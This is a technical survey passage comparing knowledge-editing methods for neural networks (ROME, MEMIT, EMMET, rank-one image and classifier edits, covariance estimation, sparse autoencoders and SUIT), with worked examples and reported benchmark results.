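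### MEMIT's softer requirement

MEMIT drops the equality constraints and treats the new associations as further terms in the error. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\|\Delta K\|^2 + \|\Delta K_E - R\|^2, \qquad R = V_E - WK_E$$

where the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the old associations count against the new ones, and Meng and colleagues typically use 15,000, with $C$ as an average over text. The solution has two equivalent forms:

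$$\Delta = RK_E^\top(\lambda C + K_EK_E^\top)^{-1} = R\,(D + \lambda I)^{-1}K_E^\top C^{-1}$$

The second form differs from the exact update only in the $\lambda$ added to the diagonal of $D$. In the example with keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, setting $\lambda$ to $1/4$ gives a weight change of about $(2.7, 1.8)$. This raises the output by 4.5 at the first key and 2.7 at the second, with a disturbance of 33. Compared with writing at the averaged key, this raises the output slightly more in the weaker context and disturbs ordinary text a third less. Neither key gets the full increase of 5, but an edit usually succeeds without it.

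For a single key, the softer requirement only weakens the edit. If $q = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is the key's whitened similarity to itself, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $q/(q+\lambda)$. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 CounterFact facts, editing one fact at a time in one layer. The results were almost the same on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's paraphrase score was 91.7% against ROME's 96.7%, and its paraphrase margin was 57.8 points against 68.7. Its neighbourhood score was slightly better, at 82.8% against 80.8%. A weaker edit would produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues had seen something similar with small numbers of edits and thought ROME's hard constraint was probably the reason.

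The comparison of EMMET with MEMIT is weaker evidence about hard constraints than it appears. Gupta and colleagues ran both on batches of up to 10,000 facts and got nearly identical results, and both damaged Llama-2-7B's performance on other language tasks to a similar degree. They suggest that exactness brings no benefit because an averaged key only approximates the fact's ideal key. A simpler explanation is that they added 0.1 to the diagonal of $D$, which turns EMMET's formula into MEMIT's with $\lambda = 0.1$. They did this because $D$ often had a very large ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues, which makes its inverse numerically unstable. If both editors multiply $C$ by a preservation weight, the stabilised EMMET should match MEMIT at a tenth of that weight. Consistent with this, they found that both editors reach the same peak score and that EMMET needs the larger weight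 to reach it.

The near-identical keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0.9)$ illustrate why the repair is sensible. Their matrix $D$ has one eigenvalue about 2,100 times the other. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal reduces the disturbance from 100 to 20, and the output at the two keys still rises by 5.0 and 4.6. If two keys are identical, $D$ has no inverse, and no exact update exists unless their target outputs are also identical. The facts about John Smith that Dong and colleagues tried to write together are such a case.

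In these experiments, each column of $K_E$ is a different fact, and the editor has already averaged that fact's samples. MEMIT averages them this way at every layer it edits, working from the lowest layer to the highest and rereading the keys each time, because changing one layer alters the keys in the next. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still describes one context-averaged key per fact at each layer. So the language-model results compare ways of writing many facts, and the evidence on many samples of one change comes from image models.

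### The first test, in image generators

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, two years before ROME, Bau, Liu and colleagues had to decide whether to use one sample or several. They edited networks that generate pictures of churches, faces and horses. A layer in such a network holds a grid of vectors, one for each location in the picture, and a key is the vector at one location. The same key tends to match similar things in different pictures, such as the tops of towers.

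In their editing tool, the user supplies the example of the value and the contexts for the key separately. To put hats on horses, a user copies a hat from one picture and pastes it onto a horse's head in another, which defines the new output. The user then marks the heads of a few other horses, and the tool computes the update's direction from the keys at those places.

An appendix gives a method for reducing many marked keys to a few directions. The squared length of a whitened key, $z_i = C^{-1/2}k_i$, measures how unusual the key is. The method discards the directions that carry the least of this information by keeping the eigenvectors of $\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ with the largest eigenvalues. If only one direction is kept, it is the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i (u\cdot z_i)^2$. Multiplying $u$ by $C^{-1/2}$ converts it back into a row for the weight change.

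The top eigenvector is similar to the average. When the noise is of equal size and at right angles, as above, the two point in the same direction. Otherwise, squaring gives unusual samples more influence. For the keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the best-fitting update along the top eigenvector raises the output by 5.9 and 1.4. These increases are less even than those from the averaged edit, but the disturbance is only 28.

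Bau and colleagues tested directions taken from one image and from several on 10,000 generated pictures per edit. For faces, they counted how many were smiling after an edit meant to produce open-mouthed smiles. For churches, they counted how many of the dome pixels became part of spires or trees. The numbers in brackets measure visible change in parts of the picture that should have stayed the same, so lower is better. The last column is for an edit to the same layer with no limit on its direction.

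| Edit | One image | Several images | No limit on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 82.12% (0.05) | 84.37% (0.04) | 90.94% (0.30) |
| Domes to spires | 90.14% (0.04) | 92.03% (0.02) | 80.69% (0.29) |
| Domes to trees | 39.72% (0.03) | 48.65% (0.03) | 41.32% (0.45) |

Edit directions from several images did better every time than those from one image, without more damage elsewhere. The improvement for smiles is larger than it seems, because 78.37% of the faces were already smiling before any edit. The direction from one image raised this by 3.75 percentage points, and the direction from several raised it by 6.00. People who compared the pictures for realism only slightly preferred the edits made from several images.

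The trees edit is the most useful case for comparing several keys with one combined key. It had rank one, so the extra images served only to choose a better single direction, and success still rose by about 9 points. The spires edit had rank ten and gained only 2 points, but its score was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. Each row reports a single edit, so some of the difference could be due to the particular pictures the user marked.

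In another experiment, the direction for removing watermarks came from ten marked images, and the value came from a single successfully cleaned picture. Before the edit, a sample of 1,000 pictures had 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. The rank-one edit removed all of them, while switching off the 60 units most correlated with watermarks left four at the bottom. One example was enough for the value here, but what replaces a watermark is simpler than a fact that has to hold across many different questions.

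### Classifiers edited from one example

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the same method to networks that recognise objects. They wanted the VGG16 classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. As their only example, they took a picture of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. The keys came from the snowy version and the values from the original, so the edit taught the layer to treat snow as road. They tested it on real photographs of seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, with about 20 photographs for most classes.

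The edit reduced errors across several of these classes, while fine-tuning on the same example did not. The edit did little damage to accuracy on images where snow should matter. On 246 test images with snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

A second single-example edit dealt with a weakness in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP classify teapots and other household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues edited the model to treat the written word as a blank area, using either a photograph of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Both versions corrected all the errors in their test. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of them, but the model then associated the word with teapots or became worse at recognising real iPods.

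A text gives a language model editor one key, at the subject's last token, but an image here gives a key at every location that the editor includes. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has a 14 by 14 grid of locations, so one image can supply up to 196 keys. The method uses the top eigenvector of these keys as its direction. The locations vary in texture and surroundings, which gives the editor some of the variety that ROME gets from prefixes, but they all share the lighting and style of one image.

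In a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used automatic tools to find features such as wheels or grass in thousands of images and change their appearance, for example by giving wheels a wooden texture. They made each edit from a few examples of one class and tested it on others. With three examples, the edits often corrected more than 20% of the errors that the new appearance had caused in other classes, even when the test used a different wooden texture. Fine-tuning helped with the class it was trained on but usually caused more errors than it corrected in the others.

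Using more examples generally corrected more errors, both in the class used for the edit and in other classes. This held in trials with 3 and 10 examples and in a finer comparison on VGG16. With fine-tuning, extra examples improved only the class they came from. An edit written at a well-chosen key therefore seems to generalise better from extra samples than unrestricted training on the same samples.

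The ablation closest to comparing one key with several removed the rank-one limit on the update. The update could then fit each sample key much more freely, but it corrected significantly fewer errors, including in the class that supplied the examples. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the limit prevents overfitting to a few examples. This is evidence against giving every sample its own direction, but EMMET's exact update would not necessarily fail in the same way, because it keeps the covariance matrix that steers the edit away from common directions. The search without the rank-one limit loses that matrix.

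### Is the low rank enough by itself?

If low rank is what prevents overfitting, choosing the key carefully might matter less than the theory suggests. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, tested this with a much simpler editor. They add a product $UV^\top$ of two thin matrices to a layer's weights, and use gradient descent to find the $U$ and $V$ that make the layer respond to the altered picture as it does to the original. The method doesn't involve a memory, an averaged key or a covariance matrix.

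On the task with altered textures, this editor was competitive with the method that Santurkar and colleagues used. Brown and colleagues conclude that, compared with that method, "much of the effectiveness is due to rank restriction alone". Together with the ablation above, this is fairly strong evidence that part of the apparent benefit of a well-chosen key comes from having few directions to fit.

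But when Brown and colleagues corrupted the test pictures, for example by blurring them, all the edits they tried lost accuracy, and the simple low-rank edits lost the most on the edited task. A plausible reason is that gradient descent can produce any row that works on the example pictures, including one that depends on details a blur removes, whereas the covariance matrix picks out the row that disturbs ordinary inputs least. If that is right, the rank limit accounts for much of the generalisation to similar pictures, and the derived direction matters more as the pictures become less similar. The experiments do not isolate the direction well enough to be sure. They also concern image classifiers, where the range of inputs and the test of success are quite different from those for reworded questions about a fact.

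Brown and colleagues also point out that their editor may need less computation. The covariance method has to collect keys from the original training data and then work with a matrix that can have 4,096 or more rows and columns, though a careful program can avoid inverting it in full. They did not time the two methods. The difference is unlikely to decide which method to use for knowledge editing, because an editor computes the matrix once per model but has to search for a new value for every fact. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, MEMIT took 7.44 hours and ROME 12.29, or about 2.7 and 4.4 seconds per fact. They note that MEMIT's program searches for the values one at a time and could run many searches in parallel. Keeping 20 keys instead of their average would add very little to either time.

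### One sample against twenty

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers on sample size in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They used rank-one edits to remove backdoors from image classifiers. To create a backdoor, they added a faint logo to a small share of the training pictures and labelled them with the wrong class. The trained model then gave that class to almost any picture with the logo. Their editor takes its key from a picture with the logo and its value from the same picture without it. It also selects which layer to edit, and may switch layers during the correction.

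The table shows how often the logo still produced the wrong class on two sets of images, with the model's overall accuracy in brackets. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.94% (93.67%) | 87.24% (69.05%) |
| Fine-tuning, 1 sample | 73.07% (90.83%) | 79.91% (65.95%) |
| Fine-tuning, 20 samples | 13.22% (91.58%) | 21.86% (68.42%) |
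| Editing, 1 sample | 1.34% (93.65%) | 1.61% (66.77%) |
| Editing, 20 samples | 0.26% (93.61%) | 0.12% (68.84%) |

An edit from one sample removes the backdoor almost as well as an edit from twenty, and far better than fine-tuning on twenty. On ImageNet, the other 19 samples mainly reduce the loss in overall accuracy, from 2.3 points to 0.2. With a second logo, also on ImageNet, the loss fell from 2.2 points to 0.1. This fits the earlier estimate for averaged keys, in which a more accurate key gives the same reach with less disturbance elsewhere.

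One sample was also enough for the edit to work with the logo in other positions. Yang and colleagues trained a model on pictures with the logo in several places, then corrected it using one picture with the logo at the bottom right. After the correction, the logo still caused errors in 6.4% of cases at the bottom right and in 9.0% to 9.5% at the three other positions they report.

They attribute the success of one sample to what the model had seen in training. For samples from an unfamiliar distribution with variability $\delta$, they assume the squared error in the estimated key is at most $\delta/m$ after $m$ samples. Guaranteeing a squared error below $\varepsilon^2$ then takes at least $\delta/\varepsilon^2$ samples. A backdoored model has already learned from pictures with the logo, so they argue that its key lies within the span of the training keys and a large sample is unnecessary.

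The first part is the familiar rule that averaging reduces noise in proportion to the number of samples. The argument about the span is weaker, because a training set usually supplies far more keys than a layer has dimensions. Its keys can therefore span the whole space, which includes any unfamiliar key. A simpler explanation is that the logo is the same in every picture, so its contribution to the key hardly varies. The noise is then small compared with the mean, and even one reading gives a good estimate.

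Their results on less uniform features are consistent with this. They used ten samples to edit a classifier of skin photographs that had been misled by various kinds of coloured patches, and the patches' effect on accuracy fell from 26 points to 1.5. They also used ten samples for a set of bird photographs in which the background misleads the model, but accuracy on the worst-affected group rose only from 62.9% to 69.2%. They give no one-sample results for either set, so we can't tell how much the other nine samples contributed.

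A knowledge edit is harder than removing a logo partly because ROME has to construct its value. To remove a logo, the editor only has to copy the right output, which the model already has for a picture without the logo. The difficulty of constructing a value doesn't depend on the number of keys, and errors in the value remain however well the samples locate the key.

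## How much text does the covariance need?

An edit written at one key still depends on tens of millions of other keys, because the editor uses them to estimate the covariance $C$, which affects both the direction of the update and the edit gain. The estimate is the average of $kk^\top$ over every token in a sample of ordinary text.

The usual amount is 100,000 Wikipedia "samples", each of which is a whole article that supplies hundreds of activation samples, or keys. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues used 100,000 articles on GPT-J and 50,000 on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard total at about 44 million keys for each edited layer. The default of 100,000 articles is still used, for example in *AnyEdit++* (2026), an editor for long answers.

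Computing the covariance on one A6000 GPU took Gupta and colleagues about 36 hours for the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J and 40 hours for those in Llama-2-7B. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) estimates 56 hours on an A100 for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. The time per layer rises from 34 minutes at the bottom to 178 at the top, because the model has to run only as far as the layer being processed. ROME, which edits one early layer, needs about an hour. These times are partly due to the software, which rereads the whole corpus for every layer. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per model on an A100 with large batches and a smaller body of text.

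### The smallest sample that works

Each product $kk^\top$ has rank one, so each new key raises the rank of $C$ by at most one. If keys have $d$ entries, $C$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and is invertible only when its rank is $d$. MEMIT inverts the sum of $\lambda C$ and the edited keys' products, so an edited key can also raise the rank by one. Gupta and colleagues therefore conclude that a single edit needs at least $d-1$ independent background keys. With $d = 6{,}400$ in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, the minimum is less than 0.04% of 44 million. ROME inverts $C$ alone, so it needs at least $d$ independent background keys.

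An inverse can exist and still be useless. With exactly $d-1$ independent background keys, there is one direction $u$ at right angles to all of them. A weight change along $u$ leaves every sampled output untouched and can still give the edited key its full intended change $r$, so MEMIT's solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,u^\top}{u^\top k_*}, \qquad g(k') = \frac{u^\top k'}{u^\top k_*}$$

But $u$ is a direction that a small sample happened to miss, and it has no particular connection with the Space Needle. If $k_*$ has only a small component along $u$, the update is very large, and other texts receive large changes in either direction.

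Gupta and colleagues tested $d$, $2d$, $3d$, $4d$ and $10d$ background keys on three models, editing CounterFact facts in batches of 1 to 1,024. The table gives paraphrase (P) and neighbourhood (N) scores in percent for 1,000 single edits with EMMET, which uses the same formula as ROME when editing one fact.

| Background keys | GPT-2 XL: P | N | GPT-J: P | N | Llama-2-7B: P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
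| $1 \times d$ | 50.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| $2 \times d$ | 94.3 | 63.6 | 97.4 | 71.8 | 99.0 | 49.5 |
| $3 \times d$ | 94.4 | 64.9 | 96.7 | 75.2 | 99.0 | 52.0 |
| $10 \times d$ | 93.3 | 66.6 | 95.7 | 76.6 | 98.3 | 56.7 |
| 44 million | 94.0 | 65.6 | 95.0 | 77.6 | 98.5 | 59.0 |

At the minimum, every score was close to 50%, including efficacy, so the edited model did no better than chance even on the edit prompt. Large batches did better with MEMIT, as the rank argument implies, because each edited fact adds its own key to the matrix. On GPT-2 XL, efficacy at the minimum rose from 50.6% for single edits to 91.6% for batches of 1,024.

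Doubling the sample fully restores generalisation but not specificity, and the neighbourhood score on Llama-2-7B is still more than nine points short. Gupta and colleagues recommend a sample of ten times $d$, which closes most of the gap. This is 64,000 tokens for GPT-2 XL and about 164,000 for GPT-J. At average article length, that means between 150 and 400 articles instead of 100,000.

A standard result in statistics predicts this order of recovery. Suppose the $n$ background keys are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. Then an exact update computed from them disturbs ordinary text, on average, by

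$$\frac{n-1}{n-d}$$

times the smallest possible amount. The factor is about 2 when $n = 2d$, 1.5 when $n = 3d$ and 1.1 when $n = 10d$. The sampling error also has no preferred direction, so it leaves the average gain on a reworded prompt unchanged and only scatters the gains of individual texts. Specificity should therefore be the last to recover. Neighbouring tokens in an article are far from independent, however, so a real editor needs more keys than the formula suggests.

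MEMIT's results are less uniform. On GPT-2 XL, its paraphrase score for single edits was higher with $2d$ keys than with 44 million (92.5% against 86.6%), but its neighbourhood score was lower (67.1% against 71.1%). When the sample is too small, the inverse of $C$ is too large on average. This raises the edited key's whitened similarity to itself, and MEMIT's soft penalty then restrains the edit less. On Llama-2-7B, the paraphrase score fell from 89.4% to 72.5% with $2d$ keys. Efficacy was also only 72.5%, so the drop reflects edits that failed outright rather than edits that failed to generalise. With $10d$ keys, the paraphrase score was 93.1%.

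### What regularisation does

Gupta and colleagues also got matrices with no inverse on Llama-2-7B when they used few background keys and batches of fewer than ten facts, probably because many of the keys were nearly identical. They fixed this by adding a small regularisation term. The usual form replaces $C$ with $C + \varepsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A direction with mean square $\sigma$ then has a weight of $1/(\sigma+\varepsilon)$ in the inverse instead of $1/\sigma$. This hardly affects well-sampled directions, but it keeps the weight finite for directions absent from the sample, so edits that use them are still penalised.

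In the two-input layer used earlier, the true mean squares are 4 and 1, and the best update at the key $(1, 1)$ disturbs ordinary text by 20. Suppose the sample contains only inputs whose second component is zero, so the estimates are 4 and 0. The best update then appears to be $(0, 5)$, with no disturbance, but its true disturbance is 25. Adding $\varepsilon = 1$ to both estimates gives 5 and 1, which changes the update to about $(0.8, 4.2)$ and lowers the true disturbance to 20.1. A very large $\varepsilon$ outweighs the data and gives $(2.5, 2.5)$, with a disturbance of 31. Regularisation can make up for missing samples almost completely, but only if $\varepsilon$ is close to the mean square that the sample missed, which the editor doesn't know.

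### Which text to sample

Adding more Wikipedia text cannot help with directions that Wikipedia rarely uses. Kwon and colleagues argue that this is why heavily edited models lose the ability to do mathematics or write code but can still answer general-knowledge questions. They also prove that weighting errors in some outputs more heavily than others would not change an exact update, so the background text affects such an edit only through $C$.

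OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, allows a direct test because its developers published its training data. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into the instruction-tuned version, computing $C$ from different texts. The table shows accuracy in percent on paraphrases, neighbouring facts, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval).

| Source of $C$ | Paraphrases | Neighbours | GSM8K | HumanEval |
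|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia | 44.3 | 48.1 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from another collection | 38.3 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| Original training mixture | 38.6 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Text generated by the model | 38.6 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

The programming scores are weak evidence for the argument, since a second copy of Wikipedia did almost as well as the training mixture. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, and the model attempted each one once. The mathematics scores are more convincing, and they also help show how much text is needed. The mixture's $C$ came from 500,000 tokens, 100,000 from each of five sources, while the first Wikipedia estimate used about 55 million. The mixture gave better protection with less than 1% as much text because its text was of a more suitable kind.

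Few developers publish their training data, so Moir, the method Kwon and colleagues propose, has the model generate the background text. The model generates 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens, which takes about two hours and yields 17 to 25 million tokens. Each passage begins with one token chosen randomly from the vocabulary. Without this token, more than half of OLMo-2's passages opened with the marker for an assistant's turn, and most continued as a chatbot's reply. The passages that began with a random token included code in several languages, mathematics, prose and quiz questions. Two to four random tokens gave slightly worse results overall than one, perhaps because such sequences are rare in the model's training data and it continues them less naturally.

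On OLMo-2, text generated by the model itself preserved mathematical ability as well as the training mixture did. Kwon and colleagues suggest that later fine-tuning had moved the model away from its original data, and that its own output would reflect this shift. On Llama-3.1-8B, after 2,000 MEMIT edits, the GSM8K score was 37.5% with Moir and 4.0% with Wikipedia, and the scores for paraphrases and neighbours both rose by about two points.

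AlphaEdit uses $C$ to decide which directions are free to change. After 20,000 edits in one batch, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with Moir and 10.9% with Wikipedia, compared with 88.2% before editing. But in the same experiment with 10,000 edits, accuracy on the edit prompts was only 47.4% with Moir and 62.0% with Wikipedia, so some of the protection may come from changing the model less.

That explanation fails for 5,000 edits made one after another. Here Moir raised accuracy on the edit prompts from 81.4% to 85.3%, on paraphrases from 21.2% to 30.6%, and on GSM8K from 0.2% to 56.5%, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 57.3% to 36.9%. Wikipedia consists largely of such facts, so a $C$ estimated from it probably protects them best. An editor that samples broader text protects them less but protects other abilities more.

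### Editing without background text

Liu and colleagues argue instead that $C$ harms generalisation. Their editor, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, so this part of the method needs no background text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, so Liu and colleagues argue that an edit to one subject will leave most others unchanged even without $C$. On facts that should not change, RoSE scored 63.3% and MEMIT-Merge, which uses $C$, scored 63.8%. On paraphrases written as plain statements, RoSE scored 60.6% and MEMIT-Merge 55.6%, though RoSE also fits its values to more varied prompts.

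Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the average shift in the layer's output between forms of a prompt from 26.1 to 17.4, which agrees with the formula for the edit gain. This measurement is better evidence than the accompanying proof, which is unsound. The proof assumes that the change in the key is at right angles to the edited key after whitening, but in that case the edit's contribution would not shift at all.

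Keys are not always so well separated. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5, and an edit that made Elon Musk the person who released the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, so $C$ did not prevent it there either. The other facts in the specificity test were unrelated to the edits, and such a test would not reveal the damage to mathematics and programming that Kwon and colleagues measured.

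LOKI, an editor proposed by Eskandar and colleagues, uses the weights to protect unrelated text from an edit. In Llama-3-8B, $W$ turns 14,336 inputs into 4,096 outputs, so it maps at least 10,240 input directions to zero, and LOKI writes only in some of these. After 100 successive zsRE edits, it scored 86% on paraphrases and 96% on unrelated facts, compared with 84% and 94% for AlphaEdit. Eskandar and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that $W$ maps to zero every direction that the training keys did not use. Protection would require the converse, that the keys do not use any direction $W$ maps to zero. If a key does have a component in such a direction, an edit there changes the output for that text. The evidence that LOKI protects unrelated text is therefore more experimental than theoretical, and its choice of layers for each fact may contribute to its good scores.

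On this evidence, a poor $C$ mainly damages what the edit should leave alone. Generalisation collapses only when the sample is close to the minimum, and then the edit usually fails on its own prompt as well. Paraphrase scores sometimes fell by a few points and sometimes rose with a few times $d$ keys, different background text or no $C$ at all. Estimating $C$ from more Wikipedia text is therefore unlikely to fix edits that fail on paraphrases.

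## Can knowledge of the model's features replace many samples?

Averaging a key over several prefixes removes the parts that vary from prefix to prefix. If we already knew which parts of a key belong to the subject, we could drop the rest, and one sample might then be enough. Researchers call such parts features. Each feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property, such as being a tower.

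The earlier estimate of the edit gain shows how much this could save. It treats each whitened reading as a subject mean of size $s$ plus context noise of size $t$. Suppose the editor knows a set of directions that contains the whole mean but only a fraction $f$ of the noise. Keeping only those directions raises the expected gain from $N$ readings to

$$\bar g \approx \frac{s}{s + f\,t/N}$$

With $f = 0.1$, one reading is as good as an average over ten.

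Knowing the model's features might also help an edit generalise to other names for a subject, where more prefixes don't help. Let the whitened mean be $p + q$ for "Space Needle" and $p + q'$ for another name, where $p$ is the part they share and $p$, $q$ and $q'$ are at right angles to one another. An edit at the first mean has a gain of $\|p\|^2/(\|p\|^2+\|q\|^2)$ on the second name, while an edit at $p$ alone has a gain of 1 on both. But if the first gain was 0.35, the edit at $p$ disturbs ordinary text about 2.9 times as much as the edit at the first mean, and any other subject whose key contains $p$ also receives the new fact. The editor would therefore have to find features that all the subject's names share and other subjects lack.

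### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

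$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

over a very large number of activations. The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The dictionary is normally longer than the activation, because models seem to store more features than they have dimensions. Training needs far more samples than any single edit, but it happens once for each layer, and every later edit can use the same dictionary.

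A transcoder has a similar structure, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates the layer's computation instead of describing one activation. A row of its first matrix determines when a feature is active, and a column of its second determines what that feature adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues described the same roles for the rows and columns of an ordinary MLP, but the transcoder's sparsity penalty keeps far fewer features active at once.

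Sparsity seems to matter in addition to the amount of data. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared public sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models with two older ways of finding directions, which they fitted to the same amount of data, in *The Knowledge Microscope*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose strengths are statistically independent. For each fact, they set the most active features to zero, rebuilt the activation and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

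| Source of the directions | Fall in probability, Gemma 2 2B | Fall in probability, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73% | 78% |
| ICA | 58% | 52% |
| PCA | 45% | 41% |
| Random directions | 5% | 3% |

The comparison is inexact because the rule for choosing the most active features can select a different number for each method. Still, with the same data, training that favours sparsity evidently yields directions more closely tied to facts.

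### SUIT: removing what most subjects share

SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit) uses a source of directions that takes less compute and is closer to PCA. The keys of 10,000 subjects from ParaRel, a collection of facts from Wikidata, form the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the keys' total squared length each accounts for. SUIT takes the first $m$ directions, just enough to reach a chosen share of the total (40% for LLaMA3-8B, and 60% for GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B). *SUIT* interprets these directions as properties common to many subjects, such as being a proper noun.

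For each edit, SUIT reads the averaged key $k$ over prefixes in the usual way. It then subtracts the common part:

$$k_s = k - U_m U_m^\top k$$

where the columns of $U_m$ are the first $m$ directions. The 10,000 keys therefore tell the editor what to leave out, and it never has to identify the features that remain. The method also keeps all the prefixes, so it adds knowledge of features to averaging instead of replacing it.

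SUIT puts $k_s$ into AlphaEdit's update formula. For a single edit that should change the output by $r$, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k_s^\top P}{c + k_s^\top P k_s}$$

Here $P$ keeps only directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and $c$ is a constant that limits the size of the update.

A small example, which leaves out $P$ and $c$, shows the effect of removing the common part. Each key has one common component and one specific to the subject. The Space Needle's key is $(3, 1)$, another landmark's is $(3, 0)$, and a reworded prompt about the Space Needle gives $(3, 0.5)$. An edit at the whole key has a gain of 0.9 on the other landmark and 0.95 on the rewording. Removing the common component moves the edit to $(0, 1)$, which lowers the gain to zero on the other landmark and to 0.5 on the rewording. The edit is then much more specific, but also more sensitive to context.

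Measurements on LLaMA3 support the first half of this. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the common part of the key accounted for 68% of the squared change that MEMIT made to the layer's output and 81% of AlphaEdit's, but only 2% of SUIT's. So most of the unwanted change from MEMIT and AlphaEdit affects neighbouring subjects through directions that many subjects share.

SUIT also restricts the value. Ordinary editors search for any vector that produces the new object, whereas SUIT searches for two unit directions, $w_1$ for the new object and $w_2$ for the old one. With $h$ as the residual stream at the subject's last token, it adds

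$$\delta = (h\cdot w_2 - h\cdot w_1)\,w_1 + (h\cdot w_1 - h\cdot w_2)\,w_2$$

If the directions are at right angles, this swaps the amounts of $h$ along them. There is moderate evidence that these two directions are the important ones. The researchers split an ordinary editor's vector into its part in the plane containing them and the remainder. The part in the plane had 24% of the squared length and gave the new object a probability of 0.67, while the remainder gave it 0.59.

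The table shows results after 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The scores count only top predictions, and the test uses only facts that the unedited model knew. P is the paraphrase score and N the neighbourhood score, in percent.

| Editor | LLaMA3: P | N | GPT-J: P | N | Qwen2.5: P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.0 | 28.2 | 90.4 | 35.8 | 84.0 | 9.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 88.7 | 31.0 | 95.0 | 49.0 | 91.6 | 43.4 |
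| SUIT | 90.3 | 74.2 | 94.6 | 67.7 | 91.6 | 72.3 |

SUIT preserves neighbouring facts far better than AlphaEdit on all three models, but the two methods have almost the same paraphrase scores. On zsRE paraphrases, SUIT scored slightly lower than AlphaEdit with LLaMA3 (85.7% against 88.7%) and GPT-J (94.3% against 97.9%), and slightly higher with Qwen2.5 (92.2% against 89.8%). After 5,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, SUIT scored 58.2% on paraphrases and AlphaEdit 69.4%, although SUIT still scored higher on edit prompts and neighbouring facts.

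An ablation on LLaMA3 is consistent with the small example. Adding only the stripped key to AlphaEdit raised the neighbourhood score from 31.0% to 74.7% but lowered the paraphrase score from 88.7% to 77.9%. Adding only the restricted value also lowered the paraphrase score, to 83.8%, but adding both raised it to 90.3%. The reason for such a large recovery is not obvious.

The exact number of directions matters little on the other two models. On GPT-J, when SUIT removed 90% of the squared length instead of 10%, the neighbourhood score rose from 63.7% to 68.5% and the paraphrase score fell from 94.7% to 93.1%. Since even the 10% setting scored much higher on neighbours than AlphaEdit, most of the improvement must come from the first few directions or the new value. The published scores for GPT-J and Qwen2.5 come from the settings that scored best on the same test, but scores differ too little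 between settings for that to matter.

In a test of implied facts using 100 edits from RippleEdits, SUIT scored 25.7% on logical consequences and AlphaEdit scored 21.0%. Both methods correctly answered every question that used another name for the subject, so that result is not evidence that the stripped key helps.

### Erasing facts through features

Chen and colleagues compare features with neurons, the individual units of an MLP. A neuron often responds to several unrelated facts, which makes it a poor target for an edit. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 neurons in each MLP layer, they used dictionaries of 36,864 features each.

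Zeroing the selected features in the residual stream after the MLP lowered the right answer's probability by about 85% in both Gemma models. Zeroing neurons chosen by a specialised localisation method lowered it by 45% and 43%. Removing one feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. The comparison somewhat favours features, because a single direction in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many neurons.

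A test of how specific the features are used five relations and varied the share of input facts that expressed them from 0% to 100%, with the total fixed at 2,591 facts. The features for these relations were strongly active on related facts and mostly inactive on others, while the neurons showed no such separation.
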